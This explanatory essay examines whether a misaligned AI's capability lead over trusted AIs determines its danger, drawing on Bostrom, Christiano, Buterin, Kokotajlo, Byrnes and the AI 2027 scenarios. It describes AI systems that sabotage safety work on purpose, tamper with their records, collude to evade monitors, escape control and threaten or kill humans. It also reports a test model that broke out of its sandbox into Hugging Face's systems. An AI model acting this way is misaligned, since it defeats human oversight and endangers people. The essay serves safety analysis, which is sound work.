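# The capability lead of a misaligned AI over the best trusted AIs

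## What the lead is and how it can be measured

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. The harm it could do depends partly on how capable it is, and may also depend on who opposes it, because the people trying to stop it can use advanced AI too. The *lead* is how far the most capable misaligned AI is ahead of the most capable AI that those people can trust and use. Some researchers think the size of the lead determines most of the danger. Others put more weight on absolute capability, on resources and position, or on whether any trustworthy AI exists.

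The same misaligned AI can be more or less dangerous depending on what AI the defenders have. Suppose it is trying to break into an electricity company's computers. If the company's engineers have no AI, they read the logs by hand, and the attacker tries a thousand ways in while they investigate one. If they have an AI developed a year before the attacker, it works at machine speed and finds many of the same weaknesses, so the danger depends on how many it misses. If their AI is as capable as the attacker, it can find any flaw the attacker can, and the engineers also own the machines and can switch them off.

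### Two views of where the danger begins

Let *M* be the capability of the best misaligned AI and *D* the capability of the defenders' best trusted AI. On the absolute view, danger begins when *M* exceeds some threshold *t*, whatever other AIs exist. On the relative view, danger begins when the misaligned AI's lead, *M* − *D*, exceeds some gap *g*.

The two conditions can come apart. Take an imaginary scale on which *t* is 100 and *g* is 30:

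| | Best misaligned AI | Best trusted AI | Lead | Absolute view | Relative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 130 | 120 | 10 | dangerous | safe |
| World B | 130 | 80 | 50 | dangerous | dangerous |
| World C | 90 | 50 | 40 | safe | dangerous |

World C looks more puzzling than it is because the formula leaves out people. Human society without any AI is also a defender. If we put it at 70 on the same scale, a trusted AI at 50 adds nothing to it, the real gap is 20, and World C is safe on both views. If the defenders had no AI at all, danger on the relative view would begin at 70 + 30 = 100, which is the absolute threshold. So the absolute view is roughly the relative view applied to defenders whose capability stays fixed.

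The real disagreement is therefore about World A. People who call it dangerous must believe that an attacker past a certain level can beat even a nearly equal defender, while people who call it safe must believe that such a defender is enough. Which is right depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much effort or capability a defender needs to stop an attacker of a given strength. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a defender has to secure many weak spots while an attacker needs only one. Where that problem is severe, *g* could be zero or even negative, and defenders would need the better AI. There would also be no fixed *t* if, as Otto and SammyDMartin argue, aligned defensive AI could delay or remove the point at which a takeover becomes possible.

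Neither view needs a sharp threshold. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied chess's Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters, to the war-making ability of states. An advantage of 400 points means about a 90% chance of winning. Kokotajlo, a self-described non-historian, guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that the Axis powers in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which by the usual formula gives them about a 15% chance. These guesses illustrate the relative view, since much the same armies would have overrun the world of 1910 but in fact lost to the Allies.

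### Which AIs count as trusted

*D* is the highest capability among trusted AIs, meaning those that defenders can actually use and have good reason to believe will do what they ask. It can be well below the capability of the best AI that isn't misaligned, because defenders may be unable to use that AI or may lack good reason to trust it.

Suppose that a misaligned AI scores 150 on a capability scale. One developer has a sound model at 149 but is still testing it in-house. Another sells a model at 147 but blocks any request that looks like hacking, including requests that defenders have to make. A third offers a model at 145 that nobody has managed to check for hidden goals. The defenders' own model, which they run on their own servers and have tested for a year, scores 140. The lead is 10 points, even though a sound model exists one point behind the misaligned AI. If the second developer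 lifts its block for the defenders, the lead falls to 3 points although no AI has improved. If somebody finds a hidden flaw in the defenders' model, the lead grows immediately.

In the first of these cases, the developer creates a *release lag*, the time between its own first use of a model and outsiders' access to it. A break-in in July 2026 shows how release lags and blocked requests can matter. An unreleased OpenAI model, taking a security test with its guardrails off, broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. But guardrails on commercial AIs had led the analysts to switch to a Chinese model, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. In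 *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security.

Access is also a matter of degree. Otto and SammyDMartin note that a defensive AI has to obey the law, because its operators are liable for what it does, while a misaligned AI can take over any server it can hack and spend any money it can steal. The defenders may have the police, public credibility and legitimate money on their side. Even so, an AI that its owners are allowed to use only within their own network is less useful to them than its test scores suggest.

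It is harder to find good reason to trust an AI than to get access to one. An older model from the same *lineage* (the successive models of one developer, built on one another or on the same methods and data) is a natural candidate for a trusted AI, because people have had time to study it. But if the newest model is misaligned because of something in those shared methods, the older one may have the same fault in a milder or less visible form, in which case it should not count towards *D*.

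### Months and points

People usually state leads in time. A *clock-time lead* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Nobody can observe that in advance, so in practice people measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A *capability lead* is the difference in level at one moment, and measuring it requires a scale. The research group Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

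The same gap can be measured in both time and ECI points. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Eight points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The two units don't convert exactly at the average rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, the most capable models of the day, has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, which is a little under 5 points in four months. The mismatch probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps, one release at a time, while the trend is a smooth line.

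The number of capability points that a month of lead represents also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A developer that stayed six months behind the frontier throughout would have fallen further behind in ECI points.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which Kokotajlo corrects his 2019 essay for confusing the two units, has the clearest account of how they differ. In his model, projects discover ideas, and the more ideas a project has, the faster it discovers new ones. Suppose first that every project keeps its ideas to itself. If ideas double every year and the leader is one year ahead, it has 200 ideas to the follower's 100, then 400 to 200, then 800 to 400. The gap in ideas grows from 100 to 400, while the gap in time stays at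 one year. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top.

Now suppose instead that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that everybody can use. In Kokotajlo's car analogy, these discoveries are a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader again starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, and the follower is gaining 100 a year, so it is one year behind. Then progress speeds up. Over the next year, both projects get 900 new ideas from public discoveries, and the leader finds another 100 privately while the follower finds 90. The leader now has 1,200 ideas and the follower 1,090. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 110 but shrunk from a year to about six weeks, because the follower now gains 990 ideas a year. Conversely,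 if progress slows sharply, a gap can narrow in ideas but take longer to close.

In the relative view, the lead that matters when one AI attacks a system that another is guarding is presumably the difference in what they can do at the time, with calendar time only a proxy for it. Kokotajlo measured the lead in clock time and assumed that the lead an aggressor needs shrinks as progress accelerates, to between 0.3 and 3 years. When a reader asked whether a lead in ideas would be the better measure, he agreed that there was probably a better model along those lines.

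But a lead also has to last long enough to be used, as Wu (2022) observes in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. An AI far enough ahead to hack into a rival's system still needs time to take control of it, during which the rival may find a way to resist. So a lead of 110 ideas might be large enough to win with but still be useless if it lasts six weeks and the takeover needs six months.

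A single index is also a weak measure of danger because it averages across capabilities. An attacker could match the defenders' AI overall but be far ahead of it at designing pathogens. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that the whole defence fails if an attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review similarly distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. The ECI is suited to detecting a broad advantage but could miss a tall one entirely.

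### Bostrom's frontrunner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made leads central to the debate with *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks in one chapter whether a single AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning one large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it tries. The concept is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, also states Bostrom's first premise in terms of a system's intelligence relative to that of other intelligent systems.

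Bostrom's argument depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far ahead. To estimate realistic gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union raced, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile. The slower country was between about one and 60 months behind, which is longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

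In the intermediate case, suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leading project starts six months before the next. The leader takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. At that point, the follower has been working for six months and is still three months from the crossover. The clock-time lead is still six months, but the capability lead has become enormous and, in Bostrom's view, decisive.

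Bostrom granted that followers can narrow a frontrunner's lead by copying its ideas, hiring away its people and spying on it. But he thought that a follower that falls too far behind may no longer be able to use what it copies, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees to leak its secrets.

The concept of a decisive strategic advantage is still in use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the pursuit of such an advantage as part of one doctrine, and quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of mere months could be decisive. RAND, the American policy research institute, has proposed a related economic concept, the "decisive economic advantage", in which capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until an early lead becomes lasting.

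By 2019, Kokotajlo was hearing a standard reply to Bostrom, that one project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. On this view, AI development should look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects at similar levels and coalitions that hold any frontrunner in check. Kokotajlo disagreed, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage. Wu, in a student dissertation, took the other side, arguing that there need be no absolute level of capability at which an AI becomes dominant, because dominance usually depends on the gap to its rivals. The United States, for example, had the atomic bomb first and did not gain control of the world. Wu adds that rivals need only enough capability to block a takeover, which usually takes less time to acquire than enough to carry one out.

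The lead of a misaligned AI is its lead over trusted AIs only, whereas Bostrom's frontrunner is ahead of every other project. This difference matters when several AIs are comparably capable. If five equally capable AIs are all misaligned and a trusted AI is two years behind them, none of the five is a frontrunner or has a decisive strategic advantage over the other four, but the defenders are still two years behind. The five might keep one another in check, or they might join forces. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo described a danger of this kind, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition against the humans in charge.

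## The case that the lead decides

The argument for the relative view starts from the fact that defenders can use AI to plan attacks too. The electricity company in the earlier example could ask its trusted AI how it would break into the company's network, then fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone attacks. The company would then be unprepared only for attacks that the misaligned AI can think of and the trusted AI can't. There would be few of these if the two AIs were nearly equal and many if the misaligned one were far ahead, because a more capable attacker thinks of more plans but a more capable defender blocks more of them.

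Suppose, as a toy model, that every takeover plan has a difficulty, measured on the same imaginary scale as the AIs' capability. Each AI can find every plan whose difficulty is below its own capability, which is *M* for the misaligned AI and *D* for the defenders' AI. The defenders block every plan their AI can find, so the misaligned AI can use only the plans with difficulty between *D* and *M*. If workable plans are scattered at random along the scale, one per 50 points on average, a lead of 10 points gives the misaligned AI about an 18% chance of having at least one plan it can use, and a lead of 50 points gives it about a 63% chance. These chances depend only on the lead, so they would stay the same if both AIs became 1,000 points more capable.

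Real defenders could do worse than those in the model, because they may foresee a plan but lack the time, money or authority to block it. If workable plans are more common at higher difficulties, the same lead also becomes more dangerous as both AIs improve. But the model also underestimates defenders, because they don't have to foresee every plan separately. For example, a filter that removes viruses from the air works even against viruses that nobody has thought of.

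### Nearly equal rivals

This argument is only reassuring if defenders will have a trusted AI close to the frontier. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect that whoever reaches a given level first will have close rivals, though not necessarily trusted ones. He argued that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that would bring almost as much economic growth and military power.

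Issawiki's page *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs why this would stop the leader from taking over. The runners-up have AIs good enough to fight back somewhat effectively, and they soon reach the leader's present level, though the leader will have advanced further by then. The page also refers to a thought experiment in which an AI that can rapidly improve itself suddenly appears when nobody else has anything like it. Its author guesses that even Christiano would expect that AI to end up in control. The AI could be the same in both cases, with only its rivals differing.

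People who replied to Bostrom that coalitions would hold a frontrunner in check often cited Christiano, but that point comes from Kokotajlo's paraphrase, not Christiano's own words. A developer slightly ahead of each of five rivals may be well behind a coalition in which all five pool their work. But a coalition helps against a misaligned AI only if its members' AIs are trustworthy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, accepted that a slightly worse AI would exist but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the environment. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will wait, while one that can hide everything will attack.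 Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee comparison in his essay. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, he argued, but AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that the circumstances differ, and gave no positive reason to expect a smooth rise.

Most of Yudkowsky's examples concern how much a small design improvement can add to an AI's capabilities. If he is right, a rival only one month behind could be far less capable. Defenders with nearly equal capabilities would then be rarer, but the capability margin could still decide the outcome. Even his example of concealment depends partly on who is watching, since an AI that can hide everything from human operators may not be able to hide everything from another AI that is almost as capable.

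### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The argument became more concrete in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In the "race" ending, one of two, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, begins with a lead of three to nine months over its competitors. Chinese government spies and hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models, and China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is only two months behind by autumn 2027. By then OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability for sabotage. They want to go back to an older model, but a committee of company and government representatives,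 worried about DeepCent, votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. OpenBrain has three older models monitoring Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third is Agent-4, which is colluding with Agent-5. OpenBrain therefore has no AI monitor that is both trustworthy and able to understand what Agent-5 is doing.

During 2028, Agent-5 gains influence mostly by giving excellent advice to politicians, officials and generals. DeepCent's AI, which is less advanced, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. But it is also misaligned, and the two make a deal against the humans. They persuade both governments to replace the two AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when robots and factories cover much of the planet, then attacks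 humans with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

The scenario is a forecast in the form of a story, so it can't prove that a lead of a few months would be enough. In it, DeepCent's AI is close enough in capability to see through Agent-5, but the humans lose partly because that AI isn't on their side. The scenario implies that a defender would need an AI that is both that capable and trustworthy.

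### Buterin and the second-strongest AI

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He left aside the scenario's dates and whether superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default.

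The lamps and filters are part of Buterin's answer to biological attack. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, rapid warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thought enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles, from spreading. Monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard to infect the world's population unnoticed. He didn't expect humanity to come through such an attack unharmed, but an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

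Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. If only the attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding bugs, it will find plenty, but if everybody has one, software developers can run it on their own code and remove the bugs before release. He expects some flaws to survive, for example where people can't specify exactly what they want a program to do, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He also argues that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human, couldn't produce secure code for those systems, then superintelligence must be much weaker than in the scenario.

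Buterin's argument about persuasion depends most directly on the size of the lead. A person alone would have little chance against a superhuman persuader, so he wants everyone to have their own AI, only slightly less intelligent than the persuader, to analyse what the persuader tells them. Because he doubts that everyone could have one in time, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

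Buterin lists the preconditions for all this. The leading AI must not control physical security everywhere, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He concludes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else keeps up even partly. He worries that a plan to build one dominant AI and align it could create such a world, and would leave no countermeasures if the alignment failed.

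The strongest AI's achievements are weaker evidence than they seem of what the second-strongest could do. In the scenario, governments waive regulations for the leading AIs' factories, and military leaders speed up their deployment. By contrast, an AI installing filters in every building would need the consent of millions of owners, and it might have to compete for materials with a much larger robot economy. Buterin's argument also depends on the second-strongest AI being trustworthy, but in the race ending it is unfriendly and soon loses its independence.

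### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy the misaligned AIs might try, including biological weapons, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He also suspected that a real conflict would be messier than the sudden victory in the scenario.

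Kokotajlo's main disagreement with Buterin was about whether such a rival would exist. He expected that by the time of the attack, the leading companies and their AIs would have bought up, merged with or crushed their competitors. The scenario doesn't spell this out for the race ending, but it was how he imagined 2028. If so, almost all the advanced technology in the story belongs to AIs working towards misaligned goals, and Buterin can't assume that everyone else's defences improve along with it. For the same reason, decision-makers don't have the slightly less intelligent analyser that was supposed to protect them. DeepCent might be able to build one, but its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust it.

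Kokotajlo also expected developers to fall behind if they made their AIs trustworthy. He called the time, money or capability they would give up an *alignment tax*. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he thought the alignment tax would set that company back by more than three months. Trusted AIs could therefore be much further behind than the ranking of companies suggests. He feared that even a six-month lag would be too long, but others disagreed.

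The two also disagreed about how to defend. Buterin prefers making targets hard to attack ("armor the sheep") to hunting down every attacker. Kokotajlo replied that this is better where it works, but that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everybody body armour. He put superintelligence in the same category as murder. He argued that it may be all right for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned. This is close to the relative view, since it makes an AI's danger depend on its rank, although he would presumably worry less about an AI that was first by only a day.

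Buterin and Kokotajlo both treat the lead as crucial and disagree mainly about how large it is likely to be. Buterin thinks policy can keep other AIs close behind the leader. Kokotajlo expects that the best trusted AI will be too far behind or that there won't be one, though he accepts that defence would be more likely to succeed if superhuman AI took longer to arrive.

The agreement is only partial. Kokotajlo pointed out that a country whose defences prevent an instant defeat may still lose a war. A power grid that can withstand hacking by a superintelligence wouldn't save France from an army of robots built by the combined economies of the United States and China. The attacker would win because of its resources, whatever its lead in capability.

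Others in the discussion asked what happens when the defenders depend on the misaligned AI for their defences. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, noted that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so if some invention would block a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, thought that people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train against the behaviour.

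Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and OpenAI is probably not carrying out the best ones, but people don't agree that this proves bad intent. An AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that OpenAI would respond if most of civil society and the government pressed it, and that a company has that kind of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true of a company that is united and already suspicious, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust their AI and worry about China instead. In his view, those leaders would first have to become suspicious, and an independent AI of similar ability would be one of the few ways to make that happen.

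Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and in the same discussion Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. The chatbots weren't much more capable than the AI such a tool would have used, so a lack of capability can't be the whole explanation. A nearly equal AI makes a defence possible, but somebody still has to build that defence and get people to use it before the damage happens. This counts against Buterin's position more than against the relative view, because it concerns how people use the AI they have.

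### A race with a smaller gap

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later published one that tests part of Buterin's idea, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, both only one month behind at the start of 2027. One of them, Elaris Labs, keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than the others do. This makes it less efficient, and it falls further behind, but its model, Elara-3, is aligned.

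When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the American government orders the two AIs to examine each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4, which is more capable, has tampered with its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 to leave the human experts unsure. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have lost its lead over China by shutting down Agent-4, because no other American model was capable enough to replace it. In this scenario, the government can switch to Elara-3, and it transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

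Agent-4 has already escaped by then. It allies with the leading Chinese AI and gets more than a dozen countries to run it, but the two misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They also know that Elara-3 will soon overtake them. So they threaten war and settle for a deal in which humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the misaligned AIs get the other three quarters. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but noted that similar things happen quite often in the war games his group runs.

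The scenario with the smaller gap thus has a much better outcome, with most people surviving and humans still in charge on Earth. But it also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the government reacts more competently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Even from close behind, Elara-3 overtakes Agent-4 only because the government gives it far more computing power, an option the government has because a trusted AI is near enough to be worth backing.

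## The case that absolute capability decides

A nearly equal trusted AI protects people only if they can turn its output into a working defence. People who hold the absolute view doubt that they can, at least against an attacker above a certain level of capability, because some attacks are far easier to carry out than to stop. Biological weapons are the usual example. An attacker has to make and release one pathogen. Even if the defenders' AI designs a vaccine the same day, people still have to manufacture and distribute billions of doses before the disease arrives. The blog The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thought future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

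### Why good AIs might not stop bad ones

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that good people will use their powerful good AIs to stop bad people's powerful bad ones. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this won't work if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good. Byrnes had already argued that it might not work even if somebody knew how to make one good.

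Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers a world with both good and bad AGIs, meaning AIs with general abilities comparable to a human's or better. He expects the good ones to fail in many scenarios, partly because attacking is often easier than defending. According to Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Byrnes concentrates on ruthless attacks made before society has strengthened its defences, and above all on an AI that sets off a full nuclear war. Such an AI wouldn't need to build weapons, because governments already have thousands of nuclear weapons. It would only have to start a war through deception or hacking, while the defenders would have to protect every nuclear state against every way of doing so.

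Byrnes also argues that people may not trust a good AI enough to let it act. An AI that needs permission for each step is slower than an attacker that doesn't. Its owners could let it act alone, but a misaligned AI posing as a good one would ask for the same freedom, and they might not be able to tell the two apart. The good AI may also lack the resources to defend everything that needs defending. If some attacks can't be stopped once they begin, the defenders have to prevent anyone from creating a bad AGI, which requires much more aggressive action than guarding a network.

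Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. In a nuclear war, for example, better passwords and larger stocks of vaccine would do little for people once the missiles had been launched. He sees three approaches that might work: forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, building friendly AGIs that defend humanity without letting people correct them or switch them off, or setting up an enormous defence system after a first AGI catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them, because sufficiently powerful and safe AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and a small mistake could be disastrous.

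In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes expected people to build dangerous AIs even if there were an easy technical way to control them. Somebody who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others may think it unethical to keep AIs subservient, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or want to see what happens. Whether humanity survives would then depend on the offence-defence balance, regulation and many other factors. Byrnes leaned towards pessimism. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree, but not that the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover could be as low as 1%.

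People who hold the relative view can accept most of this. If owners won't let their AI act, or can't give it enough computers, its test scores overstate what it contributes to the defence, and the misaligned AI's real lead is larger than the scores suggest. Three of Byrnes's four obstacles are at least partly limits on what the trusted AI is allowed or equipped to do, and better institutions could reduce them. The fourth, that attack is easier than defence, would remain even if people trusted their AI completely and gave it everything it needed.

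Herd finds the nuclear scenario less likely than Byrnes does. Herd expects that developers will mostly succeed in making AIs follow instructions and that the first groups to control AGIs will avoid apocalyptic attacks. A misaligned AI would also have its own reason to avoid nuclear war while it depends on power stations and chip factories that the war would destroy.

### What the law lets defenders do

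The defenders' AI has to obey laws that a misaligned AI can ignore. Otto and SammyDMartin consider how this would limit five kinds of organisation that might run a defensive AI. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but would have little authority to act beyond them. The police have wider powers, but can use them only on their own territory and after somebody has broken a law. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but typically not against its own citizens. A security service can act secretly at home or abroad, though discovery could also lead to escalation. An AI that had taken over the functions of a government could do anything the constitution allows, but people would first have to accept being governed that way.

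The restriction on the police matters because a takeover might not involve any crime until very late. Agent-5's advice to politicians and generals in *AI 2027*, for example, is legal. If Agent-5 gave that advice from servers in another country, an AI working for the police would have no crime to investigate and no authority to act there.

The outcome also depends heavily on the dangerous AI's owner. If the owner agrees that it has gone wrong, the defenders can stop it at once. If the owner thinks it harmless, or wants it to take over, perhaps only an official police AI could intervene, and only after the dangerous AI had broken the law. Otto and SammyDMartin consider these limits fairly firm. They imagine a defensive AI so powerful that breaking the law even slightly would provoke a huge public backlash, which it could survive only by taking over the world. Governments could pass more permissive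 laws for defensive AIs, but these might create new dangers and would be hard to pass while the public doesn't understand the risk.

Proponents of the relative view reply that a legal limit is a handicap that a better AI can offset, and that a government can reduce quickly when it is frightened enough. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, the president orders Agent-4 shut down, though too late to stop it from escaping.

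### The single domain theorem

Security engineers often use several imperfect layers of defence, hoping that one will catch what another misses. They compare the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Otto and SammyDMartin favour this approach, but it can fail because an attacker needs to win in only one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, a point they call the single domain theorem.

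They also estimate who has the advantage in six domains today. They describe the estimates as speculative and the list as incomplete:

| Domain | Balance today | What AI could add to the defence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Faster detection, and countermeasures made in many places | Whether detection can keep pace with new pathogens |
| Hacking | Moderately favours offence | Automatic repairs, and mathematical proofs that code is secure | How well the proofs scale and how fast people adopt the tools |
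| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, may favour offence | Tools that check claims and detect manipulation | Whether the truth tends to prevail |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear, depends on context | AI advisers that warn of manipulation | Whether an AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Better surveillance and faster response | Whether attackers invent new weapons |
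| Economic footholds | Uncertain | Trusted AIs that occupy important markets first | How much an attacker can gain illegally |

The theorem is true almost by definition, because if winning in some domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker that wins there has taken over. The hard part is showing that such a domain exists. The absolute view also requires that defenders lose in that domain even with an equally capable AI.

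Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that the attacker chooses where to fight, so if any form of attack favours offence, the defenders will face it. A reader objected that by this logic Russia should easily have defeated Ukraine, since it could choose among many ways to attack. German submarines also did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Tyre was unsure how to respond, but offered two possible answers. Aggressors may rarely use everything that could destroy their enemies, because they usually want to conquer them or take what they have. Very one-sided conflicts may also end too quickly for people to remember them as conflicts.

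Biology is the strongest candidate for a single domain in which capability would be enough for an AI to take over. Otto and SammyDMartin think that the ability to make an incredibly deadly bioweapon could plausibly be enough. But an AI could kill people without taking over. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* presumably waits for its robots before attacking because an earlier attack might leave nobody to keep its computers running.

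Even an attack within one domain can involve several steps. Otto and SammyDMartin imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless humanity obeys. Defenders usually have the harder job because they have to protect against many such plans at once, but they can stop a plan like this one by blocking any of its steps.

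The estimates in the table describe the balance today, so they are also weaker evidence about equally capable AIs than they may seem. Hacking favours attackers now partly because software is full of undiscovered mistakes. If both sides had an AI that could find nearly all of them, defenders could repair their code before anyone attacked it, and the advantage might pass to the defenders. In biology, defenders' capabilities would also rise, as *My response to AI 2027* emphasises, but many countermeasures have to reach billions of people or buildings.

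Herd has a different reason to doubt that equal AIs would keep one another in check. If many people had obedient AGIs that could improve themselves, one person could tell an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, underground or even away from Earth, and keep improving itself until it found an attack that works. Herd thinks that whoever does this first will probably win, and that it is likely to be somebody ruthless, because more ethical people will hesitate to risk mass destruction. A misaligned AI that escaped could do the same without orders. But this attacker wins by first building a lead in secret, so the scenario is better evidence that defenders need to detect hidden AI projects than that a lead doesn't matter.

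### Defences that nobody builds in time

Some people expect defensive AI to always stay ahead of destructive AI, as long as AI improves continuously. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Yudkowsky asked them about the missing chatbot that could talk people out of AI-induced delusions. He added that even a disaster doesn't reliably change people's behaviour. After Covid-19, governments didn't end gain-of-function research, in which laboratories give pathogens new or stronger abilities, let alone invest massively in defences against the next pandemic. If he is right, people might not use a trusted AI's best ideas even if it were as capable as the misaligned one.

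Yudkowsky's two examples may not generalise far, because no single organisation suffers most of the harm from pandemics or delusions, so none has a strong reason to pay for the defence. Hugging Face had such a reason, and it was already using AI to monitor its systems when an OpenAI model broke in. Electricity companies and banks might behave more like Hugging Face, but governments would need to pay for defences that protect everybody.

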